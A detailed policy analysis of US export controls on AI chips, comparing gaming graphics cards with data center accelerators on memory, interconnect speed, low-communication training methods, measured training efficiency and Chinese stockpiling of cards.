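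The January rule appears to remain in force. Morrison Foerster doesn't include its review policy among the main changes in the November 2026 rule. The status of the April 2025 limits is less clear, because the government imposed them through notices to companies and the January rule neither mentions nor withdraws them.

### HBM, bandwidth or capacity as the line

The possible limits divide the eight chips as follows. The limits of 2,500 gigabytes per second and 40 gigabytes are examples chosen to fall in the gaps between the chips' values.

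| What the rule would cover | Gaming cards caught | Data center chips missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any chip with HBM | None | L4, L40S |
| Bandwidth of 2,500 GB/s or more | None | L4, L40S |
| Bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more | RTX 5090 | L4, L40S |
| Bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s or more | None | All five |
| Capacity of 40 GB or more | None | L4 |

The presence of HBM is the simplest of these to check, because it is visible on the finished product and a factory can find the special connections it needs in the chip's design file. According to CSET, BIS has told factories to treat the combination of HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. The RTX 5090 has 92 billion transistors but no HBM, so it doesn't trigger the warning. A workshop can't add HBM to a gaming card later, because the die lacks the connections.

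IFP proposed a control of this kind in 2025. BIS already restricted HBM as a separate component, but not when it was part of a processor's package. IFP suggested covering any data center chip that contains the restricted type of HBM, which would let BIS reuse existing definitions. Alternatively, it suggested adding a bandwidth threshold to 3A090, which BIS could adjust more easily as memory improved.

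Neither proposal would cover the L4 or the L40S. The L40S has less bandwidth than the RTX 4090, and the L4 has less than the RTX 4070 Ti, so any bandwidth limit low enough to catch these data center chips also catches gaming cards. Missing the L40S matters more for training, because that chip has more than twice the RTX 4090's rate for 16-bit matrix operations with 32-bit sums, and large-batch training depends mostly on that rate. TPP catches the L40S but misses the H20, so a memory limit works better as an addition to TPP than as a replacement for it.

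A rule based on HBM would also give designers a reason to use other types of memory. NVIDIA's RTX6000D is a serviceable inference card that uses GDDR. The American company Groq has made inference chips that keep the weights in fast memory on the die, which is not HBM or any other kind of DRAM, so their total DRAM bandwidth would be zero. Groq's first chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a large model needs hundreds of these chips, and 3A090 would cover the chip anyway because its TPP is about 6,000.

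Buyers can also reduce the bandwidth they need by storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the chip reads a quarter as many bytes for each token. An RTX 5090D V2 then generates text as fast as a chip with four times its bandwidth running the 16-bit version, though usually with some loss of quality. Owners of faster chips can do the same, so a bandwidth limit still keeps the V2 slower than those chips, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on how fast the card generates text.

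AMD sold gaming cards with HBM between 2015 and 2019. Gaming cards have since returned to GDDR, which is cheaper and has become fast enough. The RTX 5090 has more bandwidth than the 40-gigabyte A100, which uses HBM and reaches 1,555 gigabytes per second.

Memory capacity separates the eight chips better than any other metric, misclassifying only the L4. A 40-gigabyte limit wouldn't hurt most games today. Thang and colleagues ran tests for the hardware site Gamers Nexus and found that the RTX Pro 6000, with 96 gigabytes, was only 5 to 14 percent faster in games than the RTX 5090, with 32. The RTX Pro 6000 also has about 11 percent more working blocks, which could account for most of the difference.

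But capacity is the easiest of these properties to change. The RTX Pro 6000 has three times the RTX 5090's memory because NVIDIA uses 3-gigabyte chips instead of 2-gigabyte ones and places them on both sides of the board. Workshops can make similar changes, and 3DTested mentions modified RTX 5090s with greatly expanded memory on sale in China. A manufacturer could sell a 32-gigabyte card that complies with the limit and leave the upgrade to others. Bandwidth is harder to raise this way because a second memory chip on the same connection doubles the capacity but not the speed.

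Games will probably need more memory too. NVIDIA's top gaming card had 11 gigabytes in 2017, 24 in 2020 and 32 in 2025. If developers start running language models inside games, for example to generate a character's dialogue, the model will take up memory alongside the game's images and shapes. A limit of 40 gigabytes could then affect ordinary players within one or two generations of cards.

Some consumer products already have more memory than some controlled AI chips. In 2025 Apple sold the Mac Studio, a desktop computer, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics processor can use directly. That is more than three times the H200's capacity, but the Mac Studio has about a sixth of the H200's bandwidth and far less computing power. A rule based on capacity would need a second condition, such as a minimum TPP, to exempt such computers.

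## Interconnect speed

The H20, H100 and H200 exchange data with other chips over NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second, while the three gaming cards have only their PCIe connection, which runs at 64 or 128 gigabytes per second. Gaming cards trail the largest AI chips by more on this measure than on any other. How much the gap matters for training depends on how developers divide the work.

### What the chips exchange

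The simplest way to split training across cards is data parallelism. Each card works on different examples and calculates its own gradients. The cards then average these gradients so that they all update the weights in the same way.

Take a model with eight billion parameters, whose gradients fill 16 gigabytes in 16 bits, and eight cards. Each card divides its gradients into eight parts of 2 gigabytes. It keeps one part and sends the other seven to the cards responsible for them, which is 14 gigabytes. After averaging its own part, it sends the result to the seven other cards, which is another 14. It therefore sends 28 gigabytes and receives as much. Link speeds count both directions, so the card can send at half the listed speed:

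PCIe 4: 28 / 32 ≈ 0.88 seconds

PCIe 5: 28 / 64 ≈ 0.44 seconds

NVLink: 28 / 450 ≈ 0.06 seconds

If each card is an RTX 5090 and processes 8,192 tokens per step, its arithmetic takes at least 1.9 seconds. PCIe 5 then adds 23 percent to the step, and NVLink would add 3 percent. With four times as many tokens per step, PCIe 5 adds only 6 percent, because the gradients stay the same size. The software can also reduce the delay by sending the gradients of finished layers while the card works on the rest. An H100 finishes the same arithmetic in 0.4 seconds, so PCIe 5 would more than double its step.

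The example leaves out that training this model takes 128 gigabytes of memory, more than one gaming card holds. The software can spread the weights, gradients and other stored numbers over the eight cards, at 16 gigabytes each, but the cards then also have to fetch weights from each other. That raises the traffic by half, to 42 gigabytes, which takes 0.66 seconds to send over PCIe 5.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices among the cards. Every card calculates a partial result, and the cards must add these up before the next part of the network starts. The usual design needs four such exchanges per layer in each step, so a model with 32 layers needs 128. The cards mostly have to wait for each exchange to finish, and a larger batch doesn't help because the traffic grows with the number of tokens.

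In pipeline parallelism, each card holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next card, like an assembly line. The cards send very little data, but they are idle part of the time because the last card has no work at the start and the first card later has to wait for the others. With eight cards and a batch divided into 32 pieces, the cards are idle about 18 percent of the time.

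The table compares the three methods for the same model and a total of 65,536 tokens per step. It assumes the model passes 4,096 numbers per token between layers, which is typical for its size.

| Method | Data each card sends per step | Time over PCIe 5 | Time over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 28 GB | 0.44 s | 0.06 s |
| Tensor parallelism | 120 GB | 1.9 s | 0.27 s |
| Pipeline parallelism | About 1 GB | 0.02 s | 0.002 s |

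Only tensor parallelism needs NVLink. Over PCIe 5, its communication would take as long as the RTX 5090's arithmetic. Developers of large models therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a server, where the links are fastest, and use data and pipeline parallelism between servers.

### The 600 gigabyte threshold

The 2022 version of 3A090 applied only to chips that met both a performance threshold and a link threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined the link threshold as an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of at least 600 gigabytes per second over all inputs and outputs. Connections to working memory, such as HBM or GDDR, didn't count toward the total, but PCIe did. The A100's total was therefore 664 gigabytes per second, with 600 from NVLink and 64 from PCIe.

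A chip also met the threshold if it was "programmable to have" that speed. This prevented a company from selling an A100 with a software limit the buyer could remove. As with arithmetic speed, the rule used the highest rate the manufacturer claimed.

Of the eight chips, the old rule would have covered only the H100 and H200. It would have excluded all the gaming cards, including the RTX 5090, whose TPP is well above 4,800. It would also have excluded the L4 and L40S, which have no NVLink, and the H20, whose links meet the speed threshold but whose TPP is too low.

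NVIDIA announced the A800 in November 2022, about a month after the rule. The A100 has twelve NVLink connections of 50 gigabytes per second each, and the A800 has eight, which reduces the total from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA said that buyers couldn't reprogram the chip to exceed the limit. The H800 followed in 2023, with eight connections instead of the H100's eighteen. Both chips kept the full matrix rates of the originals.

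In the example above, averaging 16 gigabytes of gradients takes 0.14 seconds on eight A800s and 0.09 on eight A100s. The whole step, including the arithmetic, is about 3 percent slower on the A800s with data parallelism and 12 percent slower with tensor parallelism. For the H800 the slowdowns are larger, about 17 and 50 percent, because the arithmetic is faster and NVIDIA removed more of the links. These figures are rough because they assume peak speeds and no overlap between sending data and calculating.

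Developers could avoid much of the slowdown by dividing the work differently among chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s without tensor parallelism. Its engineers combined pipeline parallelism with other methods and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, to manage communication. This took extra engineering time and left less of each chip for arithmetic, but DeepSeek still trained one of the best models of 2024.

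The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the link speed threshold in October 2023. Under the old rule, a designer could avoid the controls by lowering either processing performance or link speed, and lowering link speed was a much smaller sacrifice. An administration official called the new combination of TPP and density thresholds "a bright line restriction", according to Export Compliance Daily. In the document announcing the change, BIS told a commenter who wanted the transfer rate defined more clearly that it was keeping the parameter, but the new text of 3A090 doesn't contain it.

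The A800 is good evidence against exempting chips from a limit on arithmetic because their links are slow. It is weaker evidence against limiting link speed in general, because 600 gigabytes per second was a very high limit. If the H800 had been restricted to PCIe 4, tensor parallelism in the example would have taken 3.8 seconds per step, more than nine times as long as the arithmetic. Buyers would have had to use other methods instead, and the chip would have been worth much less to them.

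### A link limit for gaming cards

Games rarely use links between cards. NVIDIA used to sell SLI, which let two cards share the rendering, often by drawing alternate frames. It needed support from each game, and the frames could arrive unevenly. The RTX 3090 Ti of 2022 was the last GeForce card with NVLink, which ran at about 113 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA left it off the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090.

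BIS could therefore make slow links a condition for treating a product as a gaming card. It could reuse the threshold of 150 gigabytes per second that it set in 2022 in the entry for less sensitive chips, since all current GeForce cards are below that. Any figure between 128 and 900 would divide the eight chips in the same way, so the exact choice matters less than it does for TPP. But the sixth generation of PCIe doubles the speed to 256, and a threshold of 150 would then catch cards merely for using the standard slot.

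Adding such a limit to the exemption in Note 2 would stop a manufacturer from selling a "gaming" card with NVLink that companies could assemble into a proper training server. This seems worthwhile because gamers would lose nothing, but it would only preserve the present situation. Companies could still put eight RTX 4090Ds in a server, and the limit couldn't be used to distinguish the RTX 4090 from the L40S, because both use the same kind of PCIe connection.

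Some officials want link speed back in the rules. In April 2025 the government reportedly set one limit on link speed alone and another on links and memory combined. In a letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed a threshold for sales to China based on four measures, including interconnect speed.

To make existing gaming cards worse at training, a rule would have to set its speed limit below that of PCIe. That is harder because the card uses the same connection to receive a game's images and shapes from the rest of the computer, and it can't easily distinguish game data from gradients.

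A limit on outgoing data alone would affect games less, because a desktop card mostly receives data over PCIe and sends its pictures straight to the screen through a separate cable. Training needs both directions, so limiting outgoing data to 1 gigabyte per second would lengthen the exchange of 28 gigabytes from 0.44 seconds to 28 seconds. The limit would still affect some gaming laptops, because their graphics chip sends each finished picture through the main processor, which takes about 4 gigabytes per second at 4K and 120 frames per second.

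The manufacturer would also have to build the limit into the hardware. NVIDIA's driver for the RTX 4090 blocks cards from sending data directly to each other over PCIe, so the data has to pass through main memory. In 2024 the American company tiny corp published a modified driver that enables direct transfers.

### Training with little communication

Limits on interconnect speed are based on the assumption that chips have to communicate at every training step. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication optimization) removes that requirement for data parallelism. Each worker, either one chip or a whole cluster, trains its own copy of the model for multiple steps. The workers then average the differences between their weights and the last shared version, and use the result to update the shared model. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that this and related methods have worked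 in pretraining for models of up to 10 billion parameters, with up to 500 times less communication.

Suppose eight computers, each with eight RTX 5090s, train the eight-billion-parameter model together over ordinary internet connections of 1 gigabit per second. That is 0.125 gigabytes per second, so one exchange of 28 gigabytes takes 224 seconds. A training step within each computer takes about 2.5 seconds, so exchanging after every step would leave the cards idle 99 percent of the time. Exchanging after every 500 steps adds only 18 percent to the training time. If the computers also shorten the numbers they send from 16 bits to 4, exchanging adds about 4 percent.

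The model may learn a little less from each step because the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this on a GPT-NeoX language model with two workers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Steps between exchanges | Data sent | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1 | 200,000 GB | 34.13 |
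| DiLoCo | 128 | 94 GB | 35.35 |
| DiLoCo | 512 | 23.6 GB | 36.37 |
| The paper's own method | 128 | 6.7 GB | 35.48 |

DiLoCo's perplexity was 4 percent higher than ordinary training's when workers exchanged data every 128 steps, and 7 percent higher when they did so every 512. With four workers and exchanges every 128 steps, however, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training, so differences of a few percent may partly be noise. The 2,000-fold saving in data also looks too large, because exchanging every 128 steps should reduce traffic by a factor of about 128, unless ordinary training communicated more than once per step.

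Researchers have since tried larger models. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes experiments with up to 107 billion parameters on A800s, with the connections between workers held to 1 gigabit per second. For the largest model, the workers exchanged updates every 125 steps, compressed them to about half their size and then shortened the numbers to 4 bits:

125 × 2 × 4 = 1,000 times less data

Without these savings, sending one set of 16-bit gradients for this model would take almost half an hour. With them, sending takes under two seconds per step on average. The experiment used a small collection of Wikipedia articles and ran for only 4,000 steps, so it is better evidence of the method's speed than of whether it can produce a good finished model of this size.

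The best evidence on quality comes from SparseLoCo, a method in which workers send only a small share of the changes to their weights. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), participants around the world used it over slow connections to train a model with 72 billion parameters. The model's test results were competitive with those of open models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters, but the comparison did not include the leading companies' most advanced models.

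Waiting for the slowest worker also delays training. *NoLoCo* (2025) replaces the exchange among all workers with exchanges in small groups. In tests with models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, its training steps were twice as fast as DiLoCo's at 1 gigabit per second and four times as fast at 100 megabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found in simulations that its method needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a serious project would arrange for enough bandwidth in advance.

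Fast links still matter within each worker, which has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 72 billion parameters takes 1,152 gigabytes of memory, or at least 36 RTX 5090s compared with nine H200s. The cards in a worker have to exchange data at every step. Pipeline parallelism can reduce this traffic, but a 36-stage pipeline leaves many cards idle unless the batch is very large. A link limit therefore makes gaming cards less efficient for large models, but it doesn't prevent a developer from combining many workers built from them.

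Larger companies and governments have their own reasons to improve distributed training. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, find that it has matured rapidly since 2023 and could let Europe combine data centers that are each too small to train frontier models. At the start of 2026, Europe had chips equal to about 123,000 H100s, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. A country with many small clusters of gaming cards could in principle use the same techniques, though the links inside each cluster would be slower.

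### Fixed sets

A more ambitious idea is to let chips communicate quickly with a few preset devices and only slowly with anything else. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for technical solutions that would make it safe to exempt chips from 3A090. As an example, it described a product containing up to 256 AI chips, plus their main processors and network cards. The chips could exchange data quickly within the product, but at no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside it in at least one direction.

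Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed the idea in a January 2024 working paper. The paper's subtitle, given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, repeats almost word for word BIS's request for ways to exempt chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) credit the RAND paper with the term "fixed set" and discuss the idea further.

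For gaming cards, the set could be very small. An RTX 5090 that works at full speed in one computer but can't join a large cluster would be just as good for games and much less useful for training. BIS could then exempt it from 3A090 even though its TPP is above 4,800. This would avoid the main false positive of a TPP limit without NVIDIA having to slow the card down. A set of eight RTX 5090s would need about six years to train GPT-3 at peak rates, even if the model fitted in their memory. BIS's example of 256 H100s is far more permissive, since that set could train GPT-3 in about two weeks.

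The chips need a secure way to recognize each other. In BIS's example, each device proves its identity with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key stored in a tamperproof part of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues add that chips should detect unauthorized changes, such as modified firmware or additional chips in the set, and stop working if they find any. Another option is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip, so only approved devices can read it. The H100 can already encrypt its PCIe traffic.

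Existing security features may not be strong enough. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, manufacturers don't usually design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. The owner of a gaming card has that access and as much time as necessary. O'Gara and colleagues also note that a few compromised devices might be enough to pass averaged gradients between sets of devices that are supposed to be separate.

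Another practical objection is that chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the owner needs a way to replace one without letting unauthorized chips into the set. Data centers also use equipment from many suppliers, and a single chip or network switch can detect only its own connections, not the whole cluster.

BIS's example is a complete product whose parts the manufacturer can pair at the factory. That could work for a laptop or a console, but people buy graphics cards for gaming PCs separately and install them with whatever processor and network card they like. The card would have to enforce the limit alone, at its PCIe connection, which raises the same difficulty as with laptops that send their images over PCIe.

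Low-communication training is probably the most serious objection, because BIS's figure of 1 gigabyte per second is eight times the speed used between workers in DiLoCoX. If two sets of 256 H100s linked at 1 gigabyte per second trained GPT-3 together, exchanging its 350 gigabytes of gradients would take 350 seconds, compared with about 13 seconds of arithmetic per step. Ordinary data parallelism, which exchanges gradients at every step, would therefore be impractical, but exchanging data only every 500 steps would add just 5 percent to the training time.

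A lower limit would help, since the same exchange would take four days at 1 megabyte per second. But a gaming card can send more than that in normal use, such as when a player records a game as high-quality video. O'Gara and colleagues leave open what the set size and outside speed should be, and the answers will keep changing as training methods improve.

Chipmakers would need a reason to develop security and governance features, which could take years to reach the market. In December 2024, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of these features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. BIS doesn't seem to have adopted an exemption for fixed sets.

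## Training performance measured on consumer cards

A limit on training hardware needs a metric that predicts how much training a chip can do in practice. The rates in the earlier tables are all peaks. A real chip falls short because it has to wait for data from its memory and from other chips, and sometimes because it can't draw enough power. Engineers call the fraction it reaches model FLOPs utilization:

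utilization = useful operations per second / peak operations per second

Useful operations are those the model itself needs, roughly six per weight per token. If the software repeats some work to save memory, the repeats don't count. A metric based on peak rates ranks chips correctly only if their utilization is similar.

### Experiments on gaming cards

In *MEPipe*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) timed training steps for Llama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion weights on 64 RTX 4090s and on 32 A100s. The times were within 6 percent for every model, so two gaming cards did about the work of one A100. At the team's prices of $30,000 for a server with eight RTX 4090s and $150,000 for one with eight A100s, the gaming cluster cost $240,000 and the A100 cluster $600,000.

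The team's software, MEPipe, mainly saves memory. In ordinary pipeline parallelism, the first card has to store activations for several samples of text before it can start computing gradients. MEPipe cuts each sample into slices and starts computing gradients sooner. With four slices, this reduces peak activation memory by more than 70 percent.

The team reports a utilization of 35 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model, but that figure is too low. It is based on a peak of 330 trillion operations per second, the RTX 4090's FP16 rate with 16-bit sums. The experiment used 32-bit sums, for which the peak is 165 trillion. Each card did 116 trillion, or 70 percent of that peak, while the A100s reached 71 percent of their own peak.

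MEPipe measured training speed but didn't produce a finished model. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a finished model with two billion weights, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using 24 RTX 5090s for ten days and then 96 for another seven. On average over 15 benchmarks, it beat Qwen2-1.5B, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and came close to that model's successor.

About 72 percent of Puro-2B's operations ran in FP8 and the rest in 16 bits. With 32-bit sums, the RTX 5090's peak for that mixture is

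1 / (0.72 / 419 + 0.28 / 209.5) ≈ 327 trillion operations per second

With 24 cards, each card performed 238 trillion operations per second, a utilization of 73 percent. With 96 cards, throughput per card fell to 192 trillion, or 59 percent, because exchanging gradients took up more of each training step.

For comparison, *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports 48 to 52 percent of peak throughput for models of 0.6 to 3.2 billion weights on four H100s. Slower matrix units are easier to keep busy, but half of an H100's peak 16-bit rate is 495 trillion operations per second, twice what the RTX 5090s achieved.

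The final training run cost about $6,900, not counting failed runs, data preparation or salaries. The team calculates that an RTX 5090 offers 2.7 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as an H200, at $0.31 an hour against $4.00. These prices aren't comparable, because the H200 figure is a rental rate that covers the owner's profit and idle time, while the RTX 5090 figure spreads the team's own hardware and electricity costs over five years. An H100 bought for $25,000 costs $0.57 an hour over five years. Even if the rest of the server and the electricity double that, the H100 costs 3.7 times as much per hour as the RTX 5090 and has 4.7 times the peak 16-bit rate. The RTX 5090 may therefore have little or no cost advantage over an H100 bought at that price, though Chinese buyers can't easily get one.

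In *LLMQ*, Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) trained models on a single workstation with four RTX 4090s, moving whatever didn't fit on the cards to ordinary memory. Utilization was 54 percent for a model with 14 billion weights and 51 percent for one with 32 billion. The larger model trained at 3,400 tokens per second. At that speed, training it from scratch on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, would take six years. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of text, would take about eight hours for 100 million tokens.

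In *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on eight RTX 4090s. Their software, RoundPipe, keeps the weights in the server's main memory and sends each group of layers to the next card in turn. The 4090s reached at least 76 percent of the speed that existing software achieved on eight A800s, while the peak 16-bit rates would predict only 53 percent. The 4090 server cost $2.32 an hour, compared with $8.16 for the A800 server. Better software explains some of the difference between measured and predicted speed for large models, since RoundPipe was also up to 1.47 times as fast as existing software on the A800s. For small models it wasn't faster on the A800s, so perhaps those cards were running well below their peak.

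| Software or model | Cards | Weights | Utilization | Reported cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPipe | 64 RTX 4090 | 7 to 34 billion | 61–70% | 2.5 times, against A100 |
| Puro-2B | 24, then 96 RTX 5090 | 2 billion | 73%, then 59% | 2.7 times, against H200 |
| LLMQ | 4 RTX 4090 | 14 and 32 billion | 54% and 51% | None given |
| RoundPipe | 8 RTX 4090 | 1.7 to 235 billion, fine-tuning only | None given | At least 2.7 times, against A800 |

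The MEPipe range uses the peak for 32-bit sums, and the RoundPipe figure combines the relative speed with the hourly prices.

### How well the metrics predict training speed

TPP and the 16-bit matrix rate can be checked against these measurements of real training. *LLMQ* also reports tests of four L40S cards, and *Asuka-FM* (2026) compares an RTX 4090 with the A40, an older data center card, on an image model. Each number below is the first chip's value divided by the second's. The A40's rates come from NVIDIA's specifications.

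| Chips compared | TPP | 16-bit rate, 32-bit sums | Measured training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 / A100 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.47–0.52 |
| L40S / RTX 4090 | 1.11 | 2.2 | 1.2–1.5 |
| RTX 4090 / A40 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.97 |

The L40S row uses the 16-bit results. In FP8 the L40S was only 1.06 to 1.28 times as fast.

The 16-bit rate predicts the A100 comparison almost exactly, while TPP is off by a factor of two. For the L40S and the A40, TPP comes closer. Schultheis and Alistarh think that heat or power limits kept the L40S from reaching its peak. The L40S is limited to 350 watts and the A40 to 300, compared with 450 for the RTX 4090, so power limits could explain both results. TPP is probably closer for these cards by coincidence, because it leaves out both the RTX 4090's halved rate for 32-bit sums and the data center cards' lower power limits, and these omissions roughly cancel out.

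A limit of 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second separates the L40S from the RTX 4090 by a wide margin in their specifications, but the two cards' performance is much closer in use. This weakens the case for using the 16-bit rate as a dividing line.

If a regulator measured training speed directly, the result would depend heavily on the software. With NVIDIA's standard communication library, LLMQ's four RTX 4090s processed 4,300 tokens per second on the 14-billion-parameter model. After LLMQ changed how the cards exchange data, they processed 7,800. The change made little difference on the L40S cards. A benchmark would therefore have to specify the software, and buyers could then get higher speeds by improving it.

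### Small models and frontier models

Training Puro-2B took about 1.7 × 10²² operations, a twentieth as many as GPT-3. The table applies the speed measured in that run, 192 trillion operations per second on each of 96 cards, to larger training runs. The operation count for Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion weights, comes from *Apertus* (2025). OpenAI hasn't published a count for GPT-4, so that row uses a common outside estimate.

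| Model | Operations | Time on 96 RTX 5090s | RTX 5090s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 1.7 × 10²² | 11 days | 10 |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 200 days | 190 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 12 years | 4,100 |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 34 years | 12,000 |

The lower rows of the table are optimistic because each card was already 19 percent slower in the group of 96 than in the group of 24, and a larger model has to be split across more cards, which then depend on slow links. The Apertus team estimates that its model needs 90 days on 4,096 data center chips, which is about the same as the number of gaming cards in the table. But that estimate includes failures and other overheads, which the table omits.

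A few dozen gaming cards are enough to train a useful small model, and a few thousand might train a large one, though none of these experiments used more than 96. Leading companies have since used more than ten times as much computing power as GPT-4 took, which would require well over 100,000 gaming cards working together.

Fine-tuning and running existing models are much easier. Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and raised its score without worked examples in the prompt from 6 to about 36 percent. With RoundPipe, a server with eight RTX 4090s and at least 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory can fine-tune a model with 235 billion weights using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Limits that leave gaming cards on sale could not prevent such work.

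### Practical obstacles

Gaming cards use more electricity for the same training. Two RTX 4090s may draw 900 watts to do the work of one A100 drawing 400. Sun and colleagues estimate that, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would take about 24 years to cost as much as the buyer saved on the purchase price. Twelve thousand RTX 5090s would draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers, and a company that can afford the cards can usually afford that power.

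Problems with cooling and card size are also cheap to fix. A normal gaming card blows hot air into the case, which works badly when eight cards sit side by side. Workshops replace the cooler with a blower, a fan that draws in air at one end and pushes it out through the back of the card. According to Tom's Hardware, blower cards tend to be louder and hotter in an ordinary PC but suit dense servers better.

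NVIDIA's driver blocks direct transfers between gaming cards, which is a more serious obstacle. The Puro-2B team installed a modified driver that raised the one-way speed between two cards from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes per second. A further change let the cards exchange data with other servers without going through main memory, and more than doubled the speed of averaging data across 24 cards. The team didn't publish the details of that change because of NVIDIA's license terms. LLMQ achieved good results with an unmodified driver.

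A buyer who modifies cards also loses the warranty and can expect no help from NVIDIA when a large cluster malfunctions. Keeping spare cards solves the warranty problem at a modest cost. Fixing the cluster without NVIDIA's help requires skilled engineers, whom a large AI company already employs.

Larger clusters lose more of their time to failures. From a record of about one failure every 12 hours on a thousand A100s, Sun and colleagues estimate that a thousand RTX 4090s would lose less than 5 percent of their time. This assumes that gaming cards are roughly as reliable as A100s, which may not hold for rebuilt cards running around the clock. At the same failure rate per card, a cluster of 12,000 would have about one failure every hour. If each recovery took five minutes, the cluster would lose about 8 percent of its time.

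A well-funded buyer can therefore deal with most of these obstacles. Money helps less with each card's small memory and slow links, which limit how efficiently a cluster can train a large model. It also helps less with finding tens of thousands of cards without attracting attention.

### Gaming cards in AI work

Three of the four language-model experiments come from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Puro-2B team writes that it could not get NVIDIA's Blackwell data center chips because of policy and cost, so it used gaming cards from the same generation. Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, sponsored the computing resources for MEPipe.

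The commercial trade dates back to at least 2023, when Tom's Hardware described reports of sellers hoarding RTX 4090s for China. Workshops were already rebuilding RTX 3080s, 3090s and 4090s for AI, in some cases with twice the memory. Tom's Hardware later found blower versions of the RTX 5060 Ti, 5070 Ti and 5080 on sale in China, and described factory-like production lines that rebuild RTX 5090s for AI customers.

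Data centers that own such cards don't always use them fully. 3DTested's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* relays a report that some Chinese data centers were selling off RTX 4090Ds with 48 gigabytes of memory for about $2,700 to $5,500 each. According to the report, activation rates in the sector were below 20 percent, while a center needs more than 70 percent to make a profit. None of these accounts includes a reliable total or the number of cards used for training rather than for running finished models.

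The RTX 4060 is apparently the most popular AI accelerator in Russia. Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own* cites Russian analysts at TAdviser, who put the country's market for GPU-based accelerators at 62.7 billion rubles in 2025. NVIDIA cards made up about 84 percent of units sold. Buyers get them at a premium through unofficial channels in countries such as China and Turkey.

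The RTX 4060 has 8 gigabytes of memory and a TPP of about 970, below every threshold in 3A090. The H100's 16-bit matrix rate is roughly 33 times as high. At 16 bytes per parameter, the RTX 4060 can hold the training state of a model with half a billion parameters, so its Russian buyers are presumably running small models or fine-tuning them. The ranking also counts units, so one cheap card counts the same as one H100. It shows that people do AI work on ordinary hardware, but provides little information about large-scale training.

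### The stockpiling forecast

IAPS tried to estimate how far a determined buyer could get. Its study combines simulations with a literature review and interviews with experts. It assumes that Chinese buyers acquire as many high-end gaming cards as they can through 2035, under three scenarios:

| Scenario | How the buyers get cards | IAPS's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough not to provoke stricter controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work and policy on gaming cards stays the same |
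| Massive investment | Very large legal imports | Implausible, because BIS would react, but useful as an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, plus smuggling | Better policy and enforcement could cut the total to about a third |

IAPS forecast that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. The effort could replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, train a model with as much computing power as IAPS expected for GPT-5, but it could not keep up with the leading companies. IAPS estimated that data center chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. Gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much, so if that price ratio held, they would still provide about twice the training speed per dollar in 2035.

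The estimate for 2025 looks reasonable for chips of the H100's generation. An H100 has 4.7 times the RTX 5090's peak 16-bit rate. Adjusting for the utilization of 50 and 73 percent in the experiments above reduces the ratio to 3.2, though the utilization figures come from small models. The estimate for 2035 already looks too low for the newest American chips. Blackwell Ultra, from 2025, has about 12 times the RTX 5090's FP8 rate with 32-bit sums.

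IAPS expected the decision to stockpile to depend largely on whether China could make enough good chips of its own, and also on smuggling and foreign cloud services. The research group Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's computing power. At three gaming cards per H100, it equals about two million gaming cards, which IAPS thought might take most of a decade to collect.

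C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organization, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid an average of about $30,000 per chip, which suggests that most were data center models.

Legal imports of H200s could have made gaming cards even less attractive. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that selling the maximum number permitted would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026. NVIDIA has since stopped those shipments, at least for now.

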